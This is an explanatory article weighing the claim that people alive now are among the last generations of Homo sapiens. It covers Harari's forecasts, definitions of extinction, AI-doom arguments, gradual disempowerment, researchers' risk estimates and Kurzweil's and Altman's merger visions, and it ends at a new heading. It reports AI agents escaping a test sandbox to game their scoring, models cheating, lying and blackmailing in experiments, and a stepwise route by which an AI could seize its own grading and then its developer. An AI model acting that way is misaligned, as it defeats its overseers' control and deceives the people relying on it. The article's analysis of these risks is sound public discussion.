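# Are We Among the Last Generations of Homo Sapiens? The Claim, the Arguments and the Forecasts

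## What it would mean to be among the last generations

On 24 January 2018 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience of politicians and business leaders in Davos that "we are probably one of the last generations of homo sapiens". Homo sapiens is the human species, the only surviving member of a group that once included Neanderthals and several others. Harari meant that technology, above all biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI), would soon end the species' history. Other historians, technologists and AI researchers make similar claims but don't always mean the same thing. Some expect machines to kill everyone. Others expect people to turn themselves into something else, or to live on under the rule of machines. Many scientists expect none of this. Evidence for one of these outcomes is often not evidence for the others, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to consider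 each one separately.

### Harari's claim and how it changed

The wording comes from *AI, big data and the future of humanity*, on the technology blog TechTalks, which reports that Harari opened with the sentence at a half-hour World Economic Forum session in Davos, *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018). He had already used it in a talk on 27 February 2017, transcribed by The Singju Post, where he went on to guess that "in a century or two at most" humans like his listeners would disappear, and beings more different from us than we are from Neanderthals or chimpanzees would dominate the earth. The technology news site The Sociable and getAbstract's commercial summary of the Davos speech, *Will the Future Be Human?*, both report the same timescale for Davos. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2018), in *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship*, took him to mean decades, possibly a century.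 A century or two is the safer reading because it matches Harari's own words in 2017.

At that time he expected Homo sapiens to be replaced without a massacre. In another early 2017 talk, the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he contrasted his forecast with the film plot in which robots come and kill everybody. The species would vanish because people would use technology to upgrade themselves, "or at least some of us". In an NPR radio interview in MPR News' *Are cyborgs in our future?* (2017), he named three routes. People could rework the organic body, for example by genetic engineering, replacing natural selection with their own design. They could combine organic and inorganic parts by linking a brain to a computer or to bionic hands, eyes or ears. Or they could build wholly inorganic beings that need no organic brain, which he called the most extreme path. Each route is further from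 ordinary descent than the one before it, starting with an engineered child who still has human parents and ending with an artificial mind that people have built.

At Davos he also described how the change would come about. Sensors would collect data from inside people's bodies, computers would find patterns in it, and whoever had both the data and the computing power could "hack" human beings by predicting and manipulating what they want. He argued that engineers who can hack an organism can usually redesign it too, so the owners of the data would decide what later beings are like. Harari warned that if too few people owned the data, humanity, which had once split into classes, would split into different species.

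Gleiser thought him far too certain of all this. Gleiser found it highly implausible that anyone could monitor some 85 billion neurons and trillions of synapses, so he thought any map of the brain and body would stay incomplete. He also expected consumers and corporate ethics to hold companies back. His point about the brain has some force, but only against the argument about data, because editing a gene doesn't require a complete map of the brain and engineers have built capable AI systems without one.

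Harari later moved away from engineered bodies. In the speech printed as the World Economic Forum's *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), he spoke of three existential threats to humanity in this century, and of a world of wealthy elites and exploited "data colonies". By September 2023 he was focusing on AI that makes decisions, and Fortune (2023) quotes him in London on "the end of the period dominated by human beings", which is different from the end of human beings. He explained the change at a Tokyo university in March 2025, in the conversation recorded as Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025). He said that AI advances much faster than biotechnology. When he wrote *Homo Deus* ten years earlier, he thought the developments he described might be hundreds of years away, but companies in the United States and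 China were now telling him they could have human-level AI within five years, or even one.

When he spoke at Davos again in January 2026, he did not mention last generations in his prepared speech. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) has the full text. He argued that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it can learn and decide by itself, and that it will take over whatever consists of words, including law, books and religion. He said millions of "AI immigrants" would enter every country, take jobs, change the culture and be loyal to some foreign company or government. He asked leaders whether they would recognise such systems as legal persons, which could own property and run corporations with no human in charge. He compared the situation to that of King Vortigern of Britain, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots and then lost the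 country to the mercenaries. In that story the Britons lose power but do not die out.

He still makes the stronger claim. In The Wall Street Journal's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI*, the interviewer said that he describes AI as a new species that could replace Homo sapiens, and he answered yes. He also still has a long horizon in mind. Briefly's *'Sapiens' author warns AI's real timeline is 200 years*, a digest of news from Davos in 2026, reports that he said he means 200 years by "long term", while other people at the meeting mean about two.

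### What the dates require

A child born in 2026 turns 74 in 2100. Most people in rich countries now outlive that age, so many of today's babies will see the twenty-second century. If a generation takes 25 to 30 years, their children will be born in the 2050s and their grandchildren in the 2080s. People alive today are among the last generations, in the ordinary sense of the words, only if few or no ordinary humans are born after the middle of this century or, at the latest, its end. About 130 million children are now born each year. Either that number would have to fall almost to zero, or nearly all of those children would have to be something other than ordinary humans.

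Harari's dates look looser. A century or two from 2018 means 2118 to 2218, which leaves room for roughly three to eight more generations. "Last" is still a fair word on his scale, since Homo sapiens is about 300,000 years old and has had something like ten thousand generations. But Harari had said in 2017 that nobody would be killed, and this makes the dates tighter. People born before the change would live out their lives, and the longest life on record lasted 122 years. If the last ordinary child is born in 2100, the last ordinary human could die as late as the 2220s, slightly after Harari's range ends. For Homo sapiens to be gone by 2118, ordinary births would have to stop almost at once, unless adults also converted themselves into something else.

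A catastrophe has no such lead time, because it kills people who are already alive as well as preventing future births. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who expects a peaceful transformation can therefore agree on every date for AI and still disagree by a century about when the last human will die.

### Extinction, pseudo-extinction and disempowerment

*Extinction* means that no living members of Homo sapiens remain, though some forecasting surveys also count a population below 5,000 as extinction. *Pseudo-extinction* is the end of a species whose descendants have changed enough to count as another species. *Disempowerment* means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Harari's 2017 forecast was of pseudo-extinction, at least along the first of his routes, and his 2023 London remark describes something close to disempowerment.

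Whether a pseudo-extinction has happened depends on where one species ends and the next begins, and biologists have no single rule for that. For animals that live at the same time, the most familiar test is interbreeding. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species in 1942 as a group of populations whose members actually or potentially interbreed and are reproductively isolated from other groups. Horses and donkeys are two species because their offspring, mules, are nearly always sterile. The test applies to populations, so a person who cannot have children still belongs to the species.

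In practice, biologists apply this definition of a species less strictly than its wording suggests. Many classify Neanderthals as a separate species, even though Neanderthals had children with Homo sapiens and most people outside Africa today carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA. So when Harari speaks of beings more different from us than we are from Neanderthals, he means different in body and mind, whether or not they could have children with us.

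Ancestors and their distant descendants never meet, so interbreeding cannot be used to decide whether they belong to the same species. Palaeontologists instead divide a single lineage into named species by how far its bones and teeth have changed. Where they place the boundary is a convention, because each generation could have bred with the one before it, and only the far ends of the series differ enough to be given separate names. If people change by small steps, nobody will be able to identify the last generation of Homo sapiens while it is alive, and later taxonomists would have to draw the line in hindsight. An abrupt change would be easier to date, for instance if engineers produced a population whose chromosomes no longer paired with ordinary human ones.

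In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes two kinds of extinction by whether anyone comes after Homo sapiens, which is not a question of taxonomy. Terminal extinction happens when the species disappears entirely and forever, and final extinction happens when it also leaves no successors. A successor might be a posthuman, a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how bad a terminal extinction would be. Someone who values human beings as such would see it as a total loss, while someone who cares about the survival of intelligence or civilisation may think that little has gone wrong if capable successors carry on.

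Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher, sorts the possibilities by the path of civilisation over a very long time. His essay "The Future of Humanity" (2009) has four scenarios:

- *Extinction.* The species ends, either by dying out or by turning into something that no longer counts as Homo sapiens.
- *Recurrent collapse.* Civilisation falls and recovers again and again, without ever leaving the cycle.
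- *Plateau.* Technology and the human condition level off at or somewhat above where they stand now.
- *Posthumanity.* Development goes far beyond the present condition. Bostrom's examples of what would be enough include a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, and a large share of people whose mental capacities exceed the present human maximum by more than two standard deviations.

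Bostrom argues that collapse and plateau become less likely the longer the period one considers, because a civilisation in either state must keep avoiding both extinction and a breakthrough. If he is right, ordinary humanity will probably die out or be succeeded by something else eventually. This claim is much weaker than Harari's, because the argument applies to any sufficiently long period and gives no reason to expect either outcome this century or next.

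### Four test cases

The definitions come apart when one applies them to particular worlds. Here are four for the year 2150.

| World in 2150 | Extinction? | Pseudo-extinction? | Disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people carry edited genes and can still have children with unedited people | No | No, by the interbreeding test | Not from the editing alone |
| A small unmodified minority lives beside a large modified population | No | No, the species has branched | Probably, for the minority |
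| Uploaded minds run on computers and no living human bodies remain | Yes | Only in a loose sense | Not if the uploads govern themselves |
| Machines govern eight billion ordinary humans | No | No | Yes, if it is permanent |

Gene editing would not necessarily create a new species. As long as edited and unedited people can have fertile children together, genes flow between them and biologists would class them as one species, however much they differ in height or intelligence. Even if no unedited people remained, Homo sapiens would continue with some gene variants more common than before, much as it did when the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread among herding peoples. Harari's worry about biological castes applies without a new species, because the rich could buy upgrades that the poor could not. Castes that never had children together might eventually diverge, but becoming two species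 would take a deliberate barrier to reproduction or a very long separation.

An unmodified minority is a harder case. If 100,000 people refused every modification and the rest of the world's population could no longer have children with them, a new species would exist alongside the old one. Nearly everyone alive today would have belonged to one of the last generations of Homo sapiens in their own family line, but the claim would be false of the species. If only 4,000 people refused, the species would count as extinct under the survey rule mentioned above, even though its women were still having children. Harari's qualification that "at least some of us" will upgrade allows for such a minority, and he has not said how many unmodified people would prove him wrong.

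Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of the mind on a computer, which nobody has done with a human being. By biological definitions, a world of uploads contains no Homo sapiens. It is not a pseudo-extinction in the strict sense, because the line of parents and children has ended. In Torres's terms, the extinction is terminal, but it is not final if the uploads count as successors. The uploads might deny that anybody had died. Whether they would be right depends on whether a copy of a mind is the same person as the original, and on whether such a program has experiences at all. If it has none, many people would call the extinction final.

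In the fourth world, humans are still Homo sapiens. Eight billion of them live and have children, perhaps in good health, while machines run the laws, the economy and the weapons. This world is the closest to Harari's recent talks, but it would make his 2018 sentence clearly false. It is also the hardest of the four for its inhabitants to recognise, since people can hand over control gradually and nobody in 2150 could be sure that the loss was permanent. Bostrom has no separate scenario for it. Its technology might qualify it as a posthuman civilisation, even though its people's daily life might look like a plateau.

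### Where the main views part

Four AI terms recur in the dispute and are easy to confuse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Surveys define it differently, so a date for AGI means little without its definition. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term that the research project AI Impacts uses in its surveys of AI researchers for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion, a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965, is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an increasing pace. None of these would by itself end the species, since people could live with AGI for centuries and have as many babies as before.

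One view is that superhuman AI could end humanity within decades, most likely by killing everyone. A second is that people will merge with the AI they build or be replaced by it. If Homo sapiens ended this way, it would leave successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have both predicted a merger. A third view is that humanity will absorb AI as it absorbed earlier technologies, perhaps with great disruption, and that ordinary children will still be born in 2100 and long after.

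People who hold the three views disagree about when AI will match people, and whether its progress would then accelerate rapidly once AI systems do the research. They disagree about whether such systems could kill everyone, which is much harder than killing most people, and about how fast anyone can alter human bodies and brains when each new generation takes 25 years to grow up. They also disagree about how much weight to give to how long species usually last and to how earlier forecasts of the end turned out. The date of AGI gets most of the public attention, but it matters less than people tend to assume, because someone who expects AGI next year could consistently hold any of the three views.

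## The view that superhuman AI could end humanity within decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, have made the best-known case that AI will kill everyone. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Other researchers accept much of their reasoning but give lower probabilities, or expect people to lose control of the future but not go extinct.

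### The argument in four premises

The case comes down to four claims:

1. *Arrival.* Someone will build superhuman AI soon, unless governments stop it.
2. *Goals.* Its goals will come out of training, and its makers will not be able to choose them.
3. *Conflict.* Most of the goals it could end up with leave no place for humans.
4. *Means.* It will be able to get its way against human resistance.

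Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easy to predict but the date is hard, and they name no year. Their argument therefore implies that people alive today are among the last generations only when combined with a forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that it is close. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that AI has not shown it can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people. Others question whether AI would have the means to end humanity. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* point out that even a very strong AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world. These objections concern the pace of research and the use of weapons, factories and disease, and are separate from the claims about goals and conflict,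 which concern what such a system would try to do.

Neither claim requires a conscious machine. Yudkowsky and Soares use "goal" to mean an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, changing its methods when something blocks the way. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

### Where an AI's goals come from

Engineers train a language model rather than write its behaviour line by line. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and have it predict text or attempt tasks. An automatic procedure then nudges each number in the direction that would have improved the result. After enough rounds the network performs well, but nobody can reliably determine its goals from the numbers. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in situations like those the system trained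 on.

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to illustrate the problem. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, and it gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and a desire for sex because both helped spread genes at the time. Their descendants invented contraception and sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no food value. People can understand what evolution selected them for and still not care about it. Similarly, an AI could learn a goal that matched its makers' wishes during training but led it to do things they never wanted once it had new options.

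Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has criticised this analogy since 2023, replies that evolution had much cruder tools than AI developers have. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up rough drives, and each brain then learned over a lifetime. Developers adjust the network itself, and they can test and retrain it. Most people also still eat real food, and many still want children. The analogy shows that a trained system's goals can drift away from what the training selected for, but it can't show how far an AI's goals would drift.

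More direct evidence comes from the way companies now train their models. The Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that much recent progress comes from giving a model problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes hundreds of attempts, and training reinforces every step of those that end in the right answer. Because the program checks only the answer, training rewards a model for reaching it by cheating as much as for solving the problem.

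Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, argued in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that training already produces models that want high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He and the podcaster Rob Wiblin republished the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

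His main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania, outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it. Nobody had told them to do this. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, but he says the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Yudkowsky and Soares most need to show those two things, so the incident supports their claim about goals much better than their claim about conflict.

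The obvious objection is that today's models mostly do what people ask and understand requests well, including the unstated parts. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing already contains human concepts of help and harm, so its developers may only need to make it act on them. They might not have to get its goals exactly right, either. If the model accepts correction, people could fix the remaining faults and use each generation of models to help train the next. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, is among those who think alignment research, the effort to make AI do what people intend, is going better than expected. He still puts the chance of disaster at 25%, according to the title of his interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

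Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, as a successful con artist does. They also argue that good behaviour under supervision proves little, because a system with other goals would have reason to behave well while people could still switch it off or retrain it. This is a serious reply, but it is too strong if it means that no amount of good behaviour could count as evidence.

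The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described what better evidence would look like. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives his picture of how researchers could solve the technical problem, and the essay behind the talk divides the work into four steps. Developers first get an AI to follow instructions in situations where it could not successfully go rogue. They then check that it is not faking. Next, they study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another, until they can predict what it will do when going rogue is a real option. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out seizing control. The third step is the hard part, because nobody can safely test an AI by giving it the power to overthrow its makers.

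Researchers are some way from completing these steps. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that leading models have committed simulated blackmail, secretly changed code and assisted fraud in Anthropic's controlled experiments. Developers hope to use weaker models to supervise stronger ones and to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work. Christiano said in Toronto that nobody has yet shown these methods to be effective, according to *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

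So there is good evidence that developers can't yet choose an AI's goals with any precision, but much less evidence that its goals will be very different from what developers intend. The same methods have produced agents that would hack a company for a test score and assistants that handle most ordinary requests as users intend. Nobody knows which better predicts how a system far more capable than people would behave.

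### Would its goals leave room for people?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a superintelligence ends up with goals nobody chose, more energy, more material and less interference will usually help it achieve them, whatever they are. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the system to hate humans, but humans use land and energy and might switch it off or build a rival, so it would have a reason to remove them even if its goals had nothing to do with people. It might also kill them as a side effect, for example by covering the planet with factories and power stations until the surface became too hot for life.

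Christiano describes a similar danger from an AI that seeks a high score. Zvi (2026) spells out the steps in his commentary on the Patel interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. On a hard enough task, the surest way to a high score is to take over the grading. An AI that did so would have to stop its developers from undoing it, which could mean compromising the whole company, and protecting that position could mean taking over much more. But Zvi also lists ways the sequence could stop. The AI might collect its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decline to start because of the risks, or people might notice in time.

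The first of those exits matters because a system with a limited, short-term goal has little use for the planet's resources. The usual reply is that companies want agents that can pursue large projects for months, and that a single system with unlimited aims could be enough to end humanity if the others didn't stop it. That makes a dangerous AI more likely to appear somewhere, but it doesn't show that most AIs would be dangerous.

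Another objection is that training may give an AI at least some concern for people, because it begins with human writing and continues with human approval. Almost all possible goals would have no place for human beings, but training does not choose among them at random. Even a little concern could be enough to save humanity, because sparing it would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and a civilisation that could spread through the solar system could leave that fraction alone.

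Yudkowsky answered this in a 2024 essay with an example about money. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, and a billionaire does not give $77 to every stranger who asks. He argued that an AI would not spare humans just because doing so took few resources, unless it cared about people in roughly the right way. An AI with a distorted version of human values might prefer something it found more satisfying than actual humans, as people prefer sucralose to fruit. The example is a good reply to the idea that spare resources guarantee survival, but a weaker reply to the idea that slight concern for humans would be enough, since plenty of rich people do give far more than $77 to strangers.

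Economists would argue that a superintelligence might trade with people instead of killing them, because both sides could gain. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. But his result assumes that the stronger party can't simply take what the weaker one owns, and it doesn't guarantee the weaker party a living. If the land that feeds a worker yields more in some other use than the worker can produce, trade will not keep that worker alive. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because tractors did more work for what they cost.

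An AI seems to have more reason to cooperate while humans can still do serious harm, because breaking its agreements would risk a damaging fight. During that period, a legal system that let AIs own property and make contracts might give them another reason to avoid conflict. Once humans could no longer retaliate, only the AI's values or its need for people would protect them. The case for cooperation depends heavily on the fourth claim, about means, and is weakest in the scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

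Even where the argument works, it makes a stronger case that AI would take over than that it would drive humans extinct. An AI that wanted to protect its plans would need to stop people from interfering, but killing everyone is only one way to do that. Christiano has long treated these as separate outcomes. In April 2023 he published estimates of 22% for an AI takeover and 11% for one that leads to the deaths of most humans. Even in the second case, if a few million people survived and had children, Homo sapiens would not have reached its last generation.

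### Losing control without an attack

The computer scientist Jan Kulveit and five co-authors described a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to run, and that AI would remove that need. In their account, this could happen even if no AI plotted against anyone and each did exactly what its owner asked.

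Firms that replace workers with cheaper AI outcompete those that don't. Most people have relied on work for their income and, because they can strike or resign, for some leverage over employers. As AI takes over the work, people lose both, and more of companies' business comes from serving other machines. In culture, AI systems write more of the stories, news and arguments, and also become people's companions. Ideas could then spread because they benefit AI systems and the companies that run them, even when they are bad for people. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxes AI companies and uses machines for policing and administration would need citizens much less, and rulers could ignore what they wanted.

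These losses would reinforce one another. People who no longer earn much have less money to spend on influencing politics, and a government that depends on AI companies has less reason to restrain them. A country that held back might fall behind its rivals. David Krueger, a co-author, told the Los Angeles Times that "we are handing over more and more power to it."

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, as Kulveit and his co-authors would expect of governments with another source of income. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so the effect is not automatic. Voters could also use their remaining power early, for example by spreading the ownership of AI or by keeping some decisions in human hands. If each person had a capable and truly loyal AI adviser, people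 might even understand the danger better than they do now. Kulveit and his co-authors answer that understanding a competitive pressure is not enough to escape it, because each firm and government may still gain by going along even when everyone sees where things are heading.

This argument's main strength is that it doesn't depend on the disputed claims about alien goals, but it needs further steps to reach extinction. Without them, it leads only to disempowerment. The paper suggests that people could eventually be unable to afford food, land or energy that machines use more profitably, and that humanity might in the end die out. It gives no date for either outcome.

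### What AI researchers said in September 2026

This argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on the first stage of training large models, there and at OpenAI. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes posts in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology might kill everyone before the decade is out, within about four years, but he gave no probability. His reasons were that progress in hacking, science and the acquisition of real power was not slowing, as Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* reports, and that he had heard senior colleagues express fear in private.

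The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", meaning by about September 2036. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article changed the period to "this decade", which is less than half as long. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the figure was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's. He considers present models a low risk. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he worries about a superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself, and that he said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning one.

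On 9 September, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, about Hubinger's figure. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) quotes his reply: "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate." When the presenter asked whether he meant that AI could kill all humans, he said yes, but he insisted that nobody knows how to make such an estimate. He puts the risk well above zero because people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. In NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* he calls it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

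Hinton's timeline has changed more clearly than his percentage. He told *Newsnight* that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). In October he told The Guardian that the chance of extinction was 10 to 20% over the coming decades. Read literally, the two statements put at least half of the danger in the first ten years, though he probably would not want them read that way. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* reports him saying that he was not making a prediction and wanted only to convey that the risk was serious, like that of getting into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. He was answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained that the number rested on neither science nor research, a point on which the two men hardly disagree.

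Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation that same week and issued a statement about losing control of AI. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* quotes him as saying that in that case "most people could die". He based this on training that rewards agents for results and on the prospect that AI would soon automate AI research, which he thought could take from several months to several years.

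In Toronto in November, Christiano spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, and he would count it as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died. If developers built AI as fast as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He told Patel that the risk for the next year alone was nearer 10% than 1%. Hubinger's 10% over a decade was for the death of everyone, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Christiano told his audience that he had no quantitative model or set of similar past events from which to calculate any of this.

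At the end of September, the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with current and former staff of the big AI companies. In one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, a figure he called "ridiculously high" in the Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, according to the Italian site Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Neither report gives a time span for these figures, so they can't be compared directly with Hubinger's. Irving had explained his worry in a June interview with Reed (2026), saying that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work. He also expects a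 "phase shift" once models pass human intelligence, after which methods that work today might fail.

Sceptics often say that such warnings are marketing, because they make AI products seem powerful. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports this suspicion and another, that AI leaders want regulation that would favour their own firms. Both explanations fit chief executives better than they fit Coxon, who quit his job and called for restraint on his former employers. Researchers can have other biases, though. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to go into AI safety, and their jobs then depend on the problem being serious. Smartmania notes that Palisade admits it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Palisade had also published only 12 of its 22 interviews. The AI researcher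 Gary Marcus, who works outside these companies, fears AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible way for humanity to go extinct in the near term.

The companies' own employees do not agree either. In late November Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of these interviews in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), some researchers believe that people will always be able to outwit and control AI, however powerful it becomes, while others think AI has already crossed a critical threshold and want all training of new models to stop.

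## The view that people will merge with or be succeeded by what they build

Some people who expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans do not expect them to kill off humanity. One group thinks people will merge their minds with the machines, so some posthumans will have been born as ordinary humans. Another group thinks AI will inherit the world, much as children take over from their parents. These are very different prospects for anyone alive at the time, because only a merger would let them become posthuman themselves.

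### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Ray Kurzweil, who helped invent text and speech recognition and now works at Google, has the most detailed timetable for a merger. Since 1999 he has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2005 he has predicted that around 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence millions of times by merging with AI. He calls this the Singularity, a word he borrows from physics as a metaphor for a change too large for us to picture. He keeps both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). His reasoning has four steps, and only the first rests on a long record of measurements.

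Ray Kurzweil starts with how much computing a dollar buys, after inflation. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he puts it at 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion on the latest machine he had plotted. He calls that a 75-quadrillion-fold rise. His two figures give about 19 quadrillion, but the difference is only two doublings, or less than three years at the current pace of one every sixteen months. Growth stayed steady as engineers moved from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that this is because each generation of computers makes it easier to design the next. Carrying the trend forward is an extrapolation, but it is based on more than eighty years of data.

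Kurzweil next converted computing power into intelligence. He assumed that matching a human mind takes about a trillion calculations per second, and he read the year 2029 off his graph. Nobody knows the right number. In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith gave a range from ten trillion to a hundred thousand trillion. The date also depends on how much the machine may cost, since on Kurzweil's own figures about seven dollars' worth of hardware could already do a trillion calculations per second. Fast hardware is also no use without the right software. AI may well match people around 2029, but the graph alone is not a good reason to think so.

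The third step is the connection to the brain. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), Kurzweil predicted that in the 2030s computers the size of blood cells would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and link it to the cloud, extending the neocortex, the outer layer that handles language and abstract thought. This step is almost entirely an assumption. Computing could get cheaper for decades without anyone learning how to power such a device inside living tissue and have it exchange signals with neurons. Kurzweil points out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997%, but reading DNA is much easier than rebuilding a brain. He also counts on self-improving AI to speed up the engineering. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil still lives in utopia* criticizes him for treating progress as a straight line when its history is full of diversions and dead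 ends. This criticism is unfair to his record on computing costs, but it is a good objection to this step.

Once the link exists, Kurzweil expects the part of the mind in the cloud to have thousands of times the brain's capacity at first and millions of times by 2045. Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at sixteen months each, so the link would have to work by the early 2030s to meet that date. A twenty-year delay in the link would delay the Singularity by twenty years. Kurzweil also assumes that the extra computing would belong to the person's own mind, but it might be more like a very fast assistant that the person could consult by thinking.

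### Altman's merge

Sam Altman's argument for a merger is based more on conflict than on computing trends. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, he wrote that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will fight. He thought nobody could stop the arrival of superhuman AI, so the best outcome was for humans and machines to become one team. Otherwise, people might be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

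Altman gave no date of his own for the merge, but he reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075 and added that it would probably happen sooner than most people think. He thought it had already begun, arguing that phones already direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He counted a wide range of things as merging, from putting electrodes in the brain to becoming close friends with a chatbot, although many people have done the latter without any effect on the species.

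The conflict argument is also incomplete. Merging might put the people who do it on the winning side, but it would not stop a company or government from running the same AI without a human attached. If that version were cheaper or faster, the merged humans would still have to compete with it.

Altman has since invested in the idea and also softened it. According to The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*, he is behind a start-up that plans to connect brains to computers. But in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected many people to go on living much as they do now while at least some chose to "plug in". The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 post with a newer line, "We want to build tools to augment and elevate people", and suggests that he meant to calm people who fear for their jobs.

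### Machines as heirs

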